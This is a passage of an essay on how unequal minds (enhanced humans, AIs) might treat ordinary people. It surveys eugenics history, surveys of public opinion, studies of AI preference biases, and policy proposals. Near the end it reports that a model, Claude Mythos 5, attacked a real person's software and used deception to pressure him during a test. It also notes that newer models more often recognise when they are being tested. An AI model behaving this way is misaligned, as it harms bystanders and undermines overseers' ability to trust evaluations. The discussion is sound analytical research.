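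In *Buck v. Bell* in 1927, the US Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that Virginia could sterilise Carrie Buck. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the country could ask its "best citizens" to die in war, so it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who he thought weakened it. "Three generations of imbeciles are enough," he wrote, meaning Buck, her mother and her baby daughter. Surgeons sterilised Buck that October. Later research found no good evidence that she had a disability, and her daughter made the school honour roll before dying at eight.

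American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic sterilisation laws. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and then murdered hundreds of thousands of disabled people. Some doctors also used disabled people as research material. From 1956, Saul Krugman's team deliberately infected children with hepatitis at Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities. Parents signed consent forms, and Krugman argued that the children would have caught the disease there anyway. The research helped to distinguish two forms of hepatitis. Agar expects post-persons to use ordinary humans for great benefits of this kind, as humans use animals, but humans have sometimes used other humans this way too.

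The law then changed a great deal. Parents of disabled children formed a national organisation in 1950 and later sued for their children's education. A 1972 settlement in Pennsylvania opened its state schools to children with intellectual disabilities, and Congress extended the right to schooling nationwide in 1975. Virginia repealed its sterilisation law in 1974. People with intellectual disabilities in Oregon also began to organise for themselves in the 1970s, as People First.

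In December 2006 the United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. It requires governments to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to give them the support they need to use it. It also protects their right to keep their fertility. Robert Martin, a New Zealander with an intellectual disability who had spent much of his childhood in institutions, took part in the negotiations. In 2016 he won election to the committee that monitors the treaty.

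This history is evidence against the view that respect requires roughly equal power. Disabled people gained rights without becoming as able or as powerful as everyone else. But 79 years passed between *Buck v. Bell* and the convention, and ordinary people might not have that long if machines or enhanced humans were changing society quickly.

Ordinary humans might also lack the kind of allies that disabled people relied on to win better treatment. Many of the most determined campaigners were parents of disabled children, and any family can have a disabled child. The first enhanced people would have ordinary parents and cousins, but their great-grandchildren might not. A built mind would have no ordinary relatives, so engineers who wanted it to care about ordinary people would have to give it some other reason.

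The change is also incomplete. The US Senate rejected the convention in 2012, and the Supreme Court has never formally overruled *Buck v. Bell*. In 2022, the National Women's Law Center counted 31 states whose laws allowed someone else to have a disabled person sterilised. Many countries keep guardianship systems that let one adult decide for another, the kind of arrangement Wikler thought might one day apply to unenhanced adults.

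### What people expect, and how they react to the enhanced

In *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities* (2016), Pew Research Center reported a survey of 4,726 American adults about enhancements that did not yet exist. Seventy-one per cent expected people with brain chips that greatly improved concentration to feel superior to those without them, and 63 per cent expected the same of people with synthetic blood that made them faster and stronger. Seventy-three per cent thought brain chips would increase inequality, because at first only the wealthy would have them.

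When Pew asked about brain chips again in 2021, 57 per cent expected them to widen the gap between richer and poorer Americans and 10 per cent expected them to narrow it (Pew Research Center, *AI and Human Enhancement*). The 57 per cent is lower than in the earlier survey, but the wording had changed, so it does not show that people had become less worried. Six in ten thought most people would feel pressure to get a chip, though only 20 per cent wanted one themselves.

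These answers measure people's fears rather than how enhanced people would behave. In 2021, 70 per cent also thought that chips would go too far in eliminating natural differences between people, so some of the public must have expected both more sameness and more inequality. But fears can affect behaviour. Someone who expects contempt from an enhanced neighbour may avoid her, and then neither of them benefits from contact.

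Experiments have already found some prejudice against enhanced people. Noah Castelo and colleagues reported in 2019 that participants saw people who used products to raise their mental abilities above normal as less emotional and more like robots. Participants did not react this way to people who used the same products to restore a lost ability.

Even devices that restore an ability can make people uneasy. Oancea-Matei and colleagues told 474 Romanian adults about Maria, who has to wait for fifteen minutes at a café table, alone with a woman she has just met. The woman had a wheelchair, a bionic eye, a bionic leg, a cochlear implant or no device, depending on the participant's group. Participants rated what Maria might feel, think and do, and the reactions to the bionic eye were generally the most negative. The evidence is limited because 95 per cent of the participants were women and they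 were imagining someone else's reaction.

The choice of words may matter as much as the device. In a study by Meyer and Asbrock that the Romanian team describes, people saw users of bionic limbs as competent and warm. When the researchers called the users "cyborgs", people saw them as competent but cold and threatening. All three studies concern how ordinary people see the enhanced. They give some support to the fear of Annas and his colleagues that ordinary people might strike first, although disliking someone in a questionnaire is very different from attacking them.

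### An experiment that would tell more

Most of this research cannot separate the effects of ability, power and belonging to a different group. Researchers could do so by running 256 online towns for six weeks, each with four blue and four green players. The towns would earn real money by solving problems, and chance would decide each player's colour. The researchers would vary three conditions independently:

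- In half the towns, blue players would have an AI assistant that made them several times faster than green players.
- In half, blue players alone would make the rules, while in the others everyone would vote.
- In half, blue players would have their own name and a separate meeting place.

Each week every blue player would privately divide $10 between herself and a green player. This would cost about $61,000 in total. Each comparison would be between two groups of 512 blue players, which would give roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, even if players in the same town influenced one another somewhat.

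If having the assistant was enough to make blue players meaner, a gap in ability would be dangerous even under fair rules. If only the power to make rules had this effect, constitutions would matter more than limits on enhancement. If the separate name caused most of the meanness, governments would have a good reason not to create a legal category for enhanced people.

Players who borrow an assistant for six weeks have not grown up with an advantage over everyone else, so researchers should also follow children whose parents chose them using genetic scores, along with their classmates. The online towns could also test whether people would share an advantage if they had nothing to lose but their lead. In the last week, the blue players with assistants could vote on whether to give the green players the same assistant.

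## How present AI systems weigh humans against AIs

Today's language models are the closest existing systems to a superintelligent AI, and researchers can already test how they weigh humans against AIs. By late 2026, researchers had asked models whose wellbeing matters more, whose forecasts to trust, whose requests to refuse and which of two patients to save. The models favoured humans in some of these tests and AIs in others, and small changes to the questions often changed the answers.

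### Human wellbeing against AI wellbeing

The most alarming result comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They concluded that GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain people. They inferred this from a large number of small choices:

1. They showed the model two outcomes, such as extra years of healthy life for two different individuals, and made it answer "A" or "B". They also asked with the order reversed, because models often favour an option for its position.
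2. They gave each outcome a score that fitted the choices. The scores vary randomly around an average, so the model does not have to choose the same way every time.
3. For each individual, they fitted a curve showing how the score rose with the number of years, then worked out how many years for one individual matched a given number for another.

The curve is score = a × ln(years) + b, with a and b fitted separately for each individual. Suppose that an AI and a human have the same a, but the AI's b is higher by 1. If a is 2, one year for the AI matches about 1.6 years for the human. If a is 0.5, it matches about 7.4 years. In both cases, the AI scores 1 point higher when one year is at stake for each. The exchange rates differ because the model's scores depend less on the number of years in the second case, so an exchange rate that looks like contempt for humans may partly reflect indifference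 to quantity.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes and found that larger models chose more consistently. The largest models' preferences were circular (A over B, B over C and C over A) less than 1 per cent of the time. Larger models also tended to give low scores to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

Critics doubt that forced choices reveal real values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined a related claim from the same research, that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. The model ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but when they added one meaning "no preference", it chose that option for every pair of countries. They did not repeat the comparison between humans and AIs, which also relied on forced choices.

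One critic reran part of the experiment on a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, and found that it valued healthy years much more when they went to "you" than when they went to "an AI assistant". In writing, "you" usually means a person, so the model may not have been thinking of itself as an AI when its answers seemed selfish. Mazeika has also said that exchange rates move much closer to one to one when models reason before answering.

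Later work casts doubt on the idea that a model has a single ranking. A model with a single ranking that chose A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 60 per cent of the time should choose A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that an open-weight OpenAI model broke this rule in moral dilemmas in ways that random noise does not explain. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson (2025) gave eight models trade-offs involving their own possible interests, such as avoiding deletion or keeping their computer chips. Of 48 combinations of model and topic, only 5 showed coherent preferences, and 26 showed no sign that the model was weighing one thing against another.

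GPT-4o's forced choices were lopsided, which matters because millions of people consulted it. But these choices are weak evidence that it would have sacrificed a person to help an AI.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, used 3,000 longer dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has been faking test results, but exposing the fraud would halt trials that are helping dying patients. Each choice a model makes counts as a win for the values that support it and a loss for those on the other side, so reporting the fraud is a win for truthfulness. The researchers ranked sixteen values by these wins and losses, much as chess ratings rank players.

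They also ranked the values separately depending on whether a value concerned a human or an AI. Across ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher on average when it concerned humans, and privacy 5.9 places higher. Communication ranked 6.3 places higher when it concerned AIs, and truthfulness 3.8. More capable models ranked the values more similarly for humans and AIs.

These rankings do not show whose interests the models put first. Each list must have a top and a bottom, so justice can rank high for humans even if the model never chose justice for a human over justice for an AI. It is also unclear what privacy means for an AI. One model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both wrote the dilemmas and labeled whom each value concerned, so any errors it made would affect all the results.

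### Whose work and whose advice

Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models tend to choose things that an AI has described. They asked models to choose between two comparable items (products, scientific papers or films), one described by a person and the other by an AI. The models chose the AI-described item more often than a small panel of human judges did. This could hurt a job applicant who wrote her own letter, but it is not clearly loyalty to AIs, because the models were not told who wrote each description. They may favor text written in their own style.

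To test loyalty, researchers have to keep the content the same and change only the label. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, asked an agent built on GPT-4 to combine two forecasts, and measured how close its answer was to each. If a human forecasts 60, an algorithm forecasts 80 and the agent answers 72, the human's forecast has a weight of 40 per cent. Labelling a forecaster as human lowered the forecast's weight by about 1.5 percentage points compared with no label, while labelling it as an algorithm made no clear difference.

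That effect is tiny and would move the final answer by only 0.3 points if the forecasts were 20 points apart. Feng and colleagues also say the agent punished human errors more severely than an algorithm's, but in the regression they use to show this, the penalty rose slightly faster with the size of the error for the algorithm. They tested only one model, so the study gives little reason to expect AIs in general to ignore people's advice.

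In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) found that whether models favored humans or algorithms depended on the question. In 2024 they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. All eight gave the human a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points out of 100.

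They then showed the models ten past predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, and asked them to bet on one of the two forecasters. One forecaster was right 90 per cent of the time and the other half the time, and the human was the better one in half the trials. The models should therefore have bet on the algorithm about half the time. When the predictions were about students' performance, they chose the algorithm 70 per cent of the time, and several models often backed it when the human had the better record.

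Only the bets came with a track record, so the questions differed in more than one way. But the labels probably mattered, because the models did not show the same bias in a control experiment that called both forecasters algorithms.

Agents can also influence one another as a group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with a single correct answer and showed them seven other participants' answers, which were all the same wrong one. They measured how often a model abandoned its own answer for the group's.

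| Who the seven others were | How often the model adopted their wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants like itself | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Members of its own colour group | 16.4% |
| Members of the other colour group | 4.2% |

The models followed other AIs a little more than unlabelled participants. They followed humans slightly less, though that difference could be chance. Arbitrary colour groups produced a gap of 12.2 percentage points, more than twice the gap between AIs and humans, so the models seem to respond to being told that they belong to a group, whatever the group is. A developer could reduce this effect by not telling models which group they belong to, but a mind that knows it is an AI can still infer that it belongs to the group of AIs.

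Averaged over several ways of dividing the participants, models adopted their own group's wrong answer more often when a member of the other group gave the right one (21.4 per cent of the time) than when nobody did (16.7 per cent). This effect was smallest when the groups were AIs and humans. Still, if the ordinary woman were the only human on a committee of AIs, she might not persuade them even if she was right.

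When the models reasoned before answering, they followed unlabelled majorities only 6.7 per cent of the time, and most of the group effects disappeared. The result is therefore less worrying for systems that reason about every important decision, but many agents answer quickly to save money.

### Who gets help in gaining power

Suppose the built mind wants the town treasurer's job and asks an AI assistant to help it push out the woman who holds it. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, found that assistants were less willing to help an AI with such an ambition than to help a human with the same one. An assistant that favoured its own kind might be expected to do the reverse.

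The researchers wrote requests for help in gaining power, or in reducing someone else's, and sent them to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. They then rewrote the requests so that the user said it was an AI agent, changing as little else as possible. For comparison, they included requests, such as writing dark fiction, that would not shift power but that models often refuse for other reasons. The refusal rates below include requests about health, which the researchers left out of the comparison with AI agents.

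| What the request would do | Refusals when a human asks | Odds of refusal when an AI asks |
|---|---|---|
| Give the user power at nobody's expense | 3.1% | 2.0 times as high |
| Take power from someone without giving it to the user | 14.5% | 2.2 times as high |
| Take power from someone and give it to the user | 23.6% | 2.1 times as high |
| Shift no power | 20.3% | 1.4 times as high |

Odds are the chance of refusal divided by the chance of help. If a model had a 20 per cent chance of refusing to help a human take someone's power, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of refusing an AI. For a request that shifted no power, a 20 per cent chance of refusing a human would correspond to only about a 26 per cent chance of refusing an AI. The models were therefore more likely to refuse AIs than humans in general, especially when power was at stake.

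The bias was strongest when the AI sought to take power from an individual, as in the treasurer's case. When the target was a whole society, models refused humans much more often too, so the gap was smaller. More capable models showed a larger bias against AIs in requests about power. Across all these requests, models were somewhat more likely to refuse users who were already dominant, which might help ordinary people if enhanced neighbours tried to extend their lead.

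This is the most encouraging evidence that present models would not side with other AIs against humans, and it comes from a large and careful study, but it has serious limits. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, and a preliminary test of eight models suggested that reasoning makes refusals less common. They recorded only the first reply, so a persistent AI might get help by asking again. As Martorell and colleagues point out, an AI that expects a refusal also has a reason to pretend to be human.

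### Regard for the less able

None of these studies asked models to choose between an ordinary human and an enhanced one. Jotautaitė and colleagues came closest, with dilemmas in which one dose of medicine could save either a human or a chimpanzee. They put these to seven models, fifty times each.

When the human and the chimpanzee had equal mental abilities, every model answered that saving either was equally right. When the chimpanzee was more able, five models favoured the chimpanzee and two had no preference, whereas people in Caviola's studies tended to favour the human even then. When both patients were human, nearly all the models favoured the more able one, and much more strongly than people did.

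A model that applied this rule in the town would treat the man with altered genes before the ordinary woman. It might treat a built mind before either of them, if it counted that mind as able to suffer and die. Once the question specified everyone's abilities, these models seemed to give people no extra protection for being human.

The models may not follow such a rule. The dilemmas mentioned almost nothing except species and mental ability, which may have made ability seem like the expected answer. Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest testing whether models would give as much weight to an irrelevant trait if the question drew attention to it. The original surveys were probably also in the models' training data.

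In another test, which described two sinking boats but not anyone's abilities, the models nearly always chose to save one human over a hundred dogs or pigs. This may reflect an assumption that humans are more able, or that people expect this answer. In writing tasks, models usually refused to continue a sentence about killing or eating a cat, dog or dolphin, but most continued one about a pig, cow or chicken. Pigs are no less intelligent than cats, so this looks more like Western custom than respect for ability. If models take their view of weaker beings from custom, the treatment of ordinary people could depend on the assumptions in an enhanced society's writing.

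### Why the results point in different directions

Some of the results are compatible because they measure different things. A model can follow a majority of AIs on a logic puzzle and still refuse to help an AI gain power.

Studies also differ in what they mean by "AI", which can be the model itself, another chatbot, an agent with ambitions or a formula that predicts exam results. The models' stated trust fell when Bo and colleagues replaced "algorithm" with "LLM agent" and rose when they replaced it with "expert algorithm". A bias towards statistical formulas may have little to do with how a model would treat another mind.

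The answers a study allows also affect its results. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models say "it depends" or "equal preference" when asked which of two values mattered more. The models gave one of these answers at least 48 per cent of the time, and some gave nothing else. A forced choice would make all these cases look like preferences.

Models also change quickly. Bo and colleagues repeated their experiments in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The average gap in stated trust had almost disappeared, and the new models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the old ones had. They were also much better at betting on the forecaster with the better record. The original conclusion became outdated within about eighteen months, and most of the other studies have not been repeated.

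### Trained answers and actual conduct

Rewarding a model for good answers to thousands of questions about right and wrong may teach it what to say about the value of human life, but may have less effect on what it does during a long task when harming someone would help it finish.

Even a model's answers to different kinds of question can conflict. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which values mattered most, both ranked privacy fourteenth out of sixteen, but it came first for both when ranked by their choices in the dilemmas. The two rankings were slightly negatively correlated for each model, so the stated values did not help predict the choices.

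Part of this gap came from how the researchers asked the questions. Mahajan and colleagues found that when models could decline to rank values they had no clear view about, the correlation for one large Llama model rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few real choices were left. Reminding a model of its stated values before the dilemmas did not reliably make its choices match them, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

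A model's choice in a hypothetical dilemma is only an answer, and nobody loses any privacy because of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports a case involving a real person. During a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says that no harm resulted.

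The institute later replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet the model often said that such an attack would be harmful when the institute asked about it separately, so a questionnaire would have recorded concern for the victim despite the model's behavior.

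The case shows that a model can give the right answer about harming a stranger and then fail to act on it. It does not show that the model valued humans less than AIs, because no AI was in the victim's place. The model may also behave differently in ordinary use, because the institute had turned off safeguards against hacking.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become more considerate or better at noticing when they are being tested.

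### Evidence that would apply to far more able systems

The most useful tests would measure what a model does when it believes its actions are real, and would vary only who would be harmed. For example, researchers could give a coding agent a job that it can finish sooner by deleting files it isn't allowed to touch. The files would belong to a human in half the runs and to another AI agent in the other half, with hidden backups to prevent any real loss. If agents deleted the AI's files 5 per cent of the time and the human's 10 per cent of the time, about 435 runs of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Further runs could compare a human who follows the agent's work easily with one who needs repeated explanations, which would be closer to the ordinary woman's position than any dilemma about chimpanzees.

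A single result would provide little evidence about much stronger systems, but a trend might provide more. In PowerBench, the bias against AI agents grew with capability, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less willing to have their values changed. Researchers could use such trends to publish predictions about each new generation of models before its release. If the predictions were right for several generations, researchers would have some reason to extend them further. But every model tested so far has depended on humans for its chips and electricity, and a trend could stop holding once a system no longer did.

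Tests would also have to cover groups. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated societies of 100 agents that learned from one another's opinions and each had an arbitrary label, A or B. Some agents gave slightly more credit to messages from agents with the same label. Depending on how strong this bias was and how many agents had it, the society could split into camps unrelated to the labels, or into an A camp and a B camp that distrusted each other. Testing one agent could reveal its bias but not which kind of society would form. The simulated agents were much simpler than language models, so the next step would be to run the experiment with thousands of copies of a language model and a few humans.

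A far more able system would probably recognise many of these tests, so researchers would also need evidence that does not depend on the system mistaking a test for real use. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs to use a model's internal activity to estimate how it scored an outcome. In larger models, these estimates were nearly as accurate as scores fitted to the model's answers. Researchers could check whether the estimates also predict how a model treats people over months of ordinary work, because estimates that predict only questionnaire answers would be no better than asking the model directly.

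## Plans for a world of unequal minds

Nobody can yet test how a far more able being would treat ordinary people, so governments have to plan without knowing. They could prevent or delay the creation of such beings, spread the new abilities widely, try to shape the beings' motives, or write protections for ordinary people into law. Nearly all of these plans require somebody to enforce a rule, which gets harder as ordinary people lose power.

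### Bans on edited babies

The United States blocks edited babies indirectly. A clinic may not test an edited embryo in a pregnancy without permission from the Food and Drug Administration, and for about ten years a rider in the annual spending bills has stopped the agency from considering any such request. The ban lapses unless Congress renews it each year. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider out of its draft, but the full committee put it back within weeks. According to Undark, people at the 2025 meeting in Berkeley whispered that the ban might soon end. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that one embryo-editing company, Origin Genomics, has suggested reconsidering it.

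The Broad Institute, which licenses some of the newest editing tools, also bars companies from using them for heritable changes. That restriction does not depend on Congress, but it lasts only as long as the patents do.

In Britain, implanting an embryo with edited DNA is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, as amended. Scientists with a licence may edit embryos for research but cannot grow them beyond 14 days. Parliament made one exception in 2015, for women whose mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy and carry a little DNA of their own) would give their children a serious disease. Clinics may use a donor's mitochondria instead. In July 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight babies born this way.

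The Oviedo Convention is a 1997 treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries. It allows changes to a person's genes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to alter the genes of descendants. About thirty members have ratified it. Britain and Germany have not, but their own laws forbid starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo.

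These bans serve the aims of the lawyers who proposed a treaty to preserve the human species, and of Agar, who thinks it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons. Their main weakness is that parents can travel abroad. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a boy from an embryo with donated mitochondria. His team had transferred the embryo in Mexico because the American rider covers that procedure. Undark reports that the founder of one embryo-editing company considered running trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, and that another company, Preventive, has considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

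Parents can send data abroad even more easily than they can travel. British clinics may not choose embryos by predicted IQ, but *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some patients were using data-protection law to obtain their embryos' genetic data, then paying an American company to score it.

A ban that rich parents can evade would keep the number of enhanced children small, but nearly all of them would come from rich families. That could produce the hereditary class that Fukuyama feared. Such a ban would still be better than none while editing is unsafe. Once editing is safe, governments will need another reason to forbid it, and they will have to weigh that reason against the inequality the ban creates.

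Bans have an advantage over most later protections because ordinary people can enforce them before anyone more able exists. Boy Vijlbrief, a medical ethicist in Rotterdam, described the Collingridge dilemma to Undark. While a technology is new, governments know too little to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, it may be too late. He thinks the best moment to regulate embryo editing may come soon.

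### A speed limit for AI

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, so he was asking for limits on his own company as well as its rivals. In November he proposed five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

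1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training one of the most capable models or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
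5. The law would moderate how fast abilities advance across the whole industry.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of this voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting the model do research on future models, and it has delayed training its next model from November to January. The law Amodei wants would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

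Even a short wait could matter if AI began to improve itself quickly. Suppose the first model takes 120 days to build, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The tenth would then take less than six hours. The table shows how long all ten would take with a wait between models.

| Wait after each model | Time to build ten models |
|---|---|
| None | 240 days |
| 14 days | 366 days |
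| 60 days | 780 days |
| 90 days | 1,050 days |

The whole series would take at most 240 days without a wait, however many models it included, but a wait adds at least its own length for every extra model. The real delay would be shorter than the table shows, because the previous model could keep working during the wait. A company might also release many small improvements and deny that any was "significantly" more capable.

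This plan suits people who think respect depends on power, since it gives ordinary people time to act while machines still need them. It is less clear whether they would use that time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei also rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would slow China by restricting its access to chips and data centres. But the more these restrictions held China back, the less reason its government might have to sign an agreement that kept it behind.

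Amodei says that one company refusing to cooperate would be enough to put the public at risk, so he wants a law that binds everyone. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says they cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A national law looks harder to pass. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised one, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they enact. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, although *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also called for guardrails. A speed limit would also favor whichever company was ahead when it began, so legislators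 should not let the leading companies write it.

### The Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to reach an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

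Burnham's own advisers have shown how hard the first of these would be. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter dated 29 November in which the heads of the UK AI Security Institute told Burnham that nobody yet knows how to make an AI model reliably do what its developers want. A government could therefore sign a promise to keep control of AI without knowing how to fulfil it.

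The other guardrails would require things that companies already know how to do, such as reporting an incident or letting an inspector in. They are the more useful part of the plan, but the G20 works by consensus and has no way to punish a member that ignores an agreement. The countries with the most advanced companies would have to pass national laws to enforce the compact.

### Sharing the new abilities

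If Buchanan is right that enhancement cannot raise anyone's moral status, the remaining danger is a gap in ability and power. The obvious response is to give everyone the same enhancements. A government could pay for them, as it pays for vaccines and schools. But at the present price of $50,000, free screening for the parents of all 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year would cost $180 billion a year, excluding IVF.

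Buchanan wanted to bring prices down sooner. In 2011 he, Tony Cole and Robert Keohane proposed a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, which would look for valuable inventions that were spreading too slowly. It could offer prizes, or longer patents for companies that made their products widely available. As a last resort, it could let other manufacturers copy an invention, with compensation for the patent holder.

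HIV drugs show why speed matters. Effective combinations of drugs became available in rich countries in 1996, at more than $10,000 a year per patient. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a version for $350 a year, but at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking such drugs, and millions of others had died. The drugs eventually spread, and someone who starts treatment in 2026 gets about the same benefit as someone who started earlier.

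Suppose an implant raises a person's ability once, from 100 to 130, and rich people buy it ten years before everyone else. During those ten years they may well take the best jobs and houses, but the gap in ability closes as soon as the others get the implant.

The gap would not close if early users could build on their gains. Suppose instead that the implant raises ability by 7 per cent a year because its users keep designing better versions. One late group in the table starts ten years after the rich and then improves at the same rate. The other gets each new version two years after the rich.

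| Year | Rich users | Ten years behind | Two years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 197 | 100 | 172 |
| 20 | 387 | 197 | 338 |
| 30 | 761 | 387 | 665 |

The people ten years behind remain at about half the ability of the rich, however long they use the implant. Cutting the delay to two years would raise them to 87 per cent, which is a strong argument for Buchanan's institute. The gap would close if latecomers could go straight to the newest version. That might be possible with software, but not with embryo editing, which cannot be done after birth.

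Sharing does nothing for people who refuse enhancement, or for their children, as with Bognar's underclass. It also would not make ordinary people equal to a built mind. If the town gave every resident free use of the built mind, the ordinary woman would have excellent advice, but she would not gain the mind's ability.

The institute would also need governments to overrule their own companies. Several governments have let manufacturers copy patented HIV drugs, but those patents belonged to foreign companies. A government would find it much harder to give away an enhancement that its own companies had invented and that kept its citizens ahead of the rest of the world, and the countries left behind could not force it to share.

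### Improving people's morals

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that making people cleverer would be dangerous unless their morals improved too. It is easier to harm people than to help them. Almost anyone with a car could kill several pedestrians in a few seconds, but few people get the chance to save as many. Advanced technology widens this difference, because one person may be able to release an engineered disease that kills far more people than anyone could save as quickly.

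Persson and Savulescu's argument depends on how many people are able to destroy civilisation. Suppose one person in a million would do it if they could. If 80,000 people are clever enough, there is about an 8 per cent chance that at least one of them is willing. If enhancement raises the number to 80 million, about 80 would be willing. Persson and Savulescu therefore wanted research into drugs and genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

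John Harris objected in 2011 that using biomedical means to make people more moral would threaten their freedom to do wrong. Drawing on Milton, he argued that people deserve no credit for doing right if they could not do otherwise. He also thought that people become better mainly by reasoning better, so he saw cognitive enhancement as part of the solution.

Persson and Savulescu had a good reply, which was that most decent people already find it almost unthinkable to torture a child, and nobody regards them as less free for it. A treatment that gave others the same reluctance would leave them as free as decent people are now. Harris's objection is stronger against a device that stopped people whenever they were about to commit murder, because it would leave the intention in place and remove only the choice. Being good at reasoning does not reliably make people kind, as the Wannsee conference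 showed.

Nobody has a treatment that reliably improves moral behaviour. Early experiments suggested that the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting, but a much larger study in 2020 found no overall effect on trust. In 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin made Dutch men favour other Dutch men over outsiders. A similar effect in enhanced people might lead them to favour each other over ordinary humans. Molly Crockett and colleagues found in 2010 that a single dose of the antidepressant citalopram made volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. That effect might make post-persons less willing to use ordinary humans in harmful research. But the same volunteers were less likely to reject unfair offers of money, so the drug may make people reluctant to harm anyone, including those who deserve punishment.

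The plan to make people more altruistic suits those who expect some descendants to become too powerful for any police force to control, because only the descendants' own motives would then restrain them. It would need to start early in life, because callous adults are unlikely to volunteer and a government that could alter its citizens' motives by force would itself be a serious danger. Parents could choose the change for their children, but many might worry that a more altruistic child would lose out to a selfish one.

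Even a successful treatment might protect ordinary people less than they hoped, because a perfectly just post-person could still sacrifice them if Agar is right about moral status. Ordinary people would want descendants who cared about them in particular as well as about justice.

### Writing down how machines should behave

AI developers already try to choose their systems' motives, and several publish the principles they train towards. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that models should serve what people value, within firm limits that OpenAI sets. Models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people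 value.

OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, on the grounds that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. This makes sense because no rulebook could cover everything an AI might do, but judgement is harder to check than obedience. An inspector can see whether a machine broke a rule against deleting a stranger's files, but two honest inspectors may disagree about whether it "cared" about the stranger.

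Putting faithfulness first protects ordinary people only if they are among those giving the instructions. If the enhanced residents own the built mind and ask it to design the tax system, a perfectly faithful machine would make them more powerful. The values of harm minimisation and human agency ought to limit this, and OpenAI's firm limits might too, but the ordinary woman has no say in setting those limits, and OpenAI could change them without asking her.

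A machine may also fail to follow the principles. Claude Mythos 5 could explain why attacking a stranger's software was harmful and still attack it. Publishing the principles at least lets outsiders compare a system's conduct with what its developer intended. A regulator could also require developers to publish every serious breach alongside the principles. This would protect people as long as the regulator understood the machine well enough to recognise a breach.

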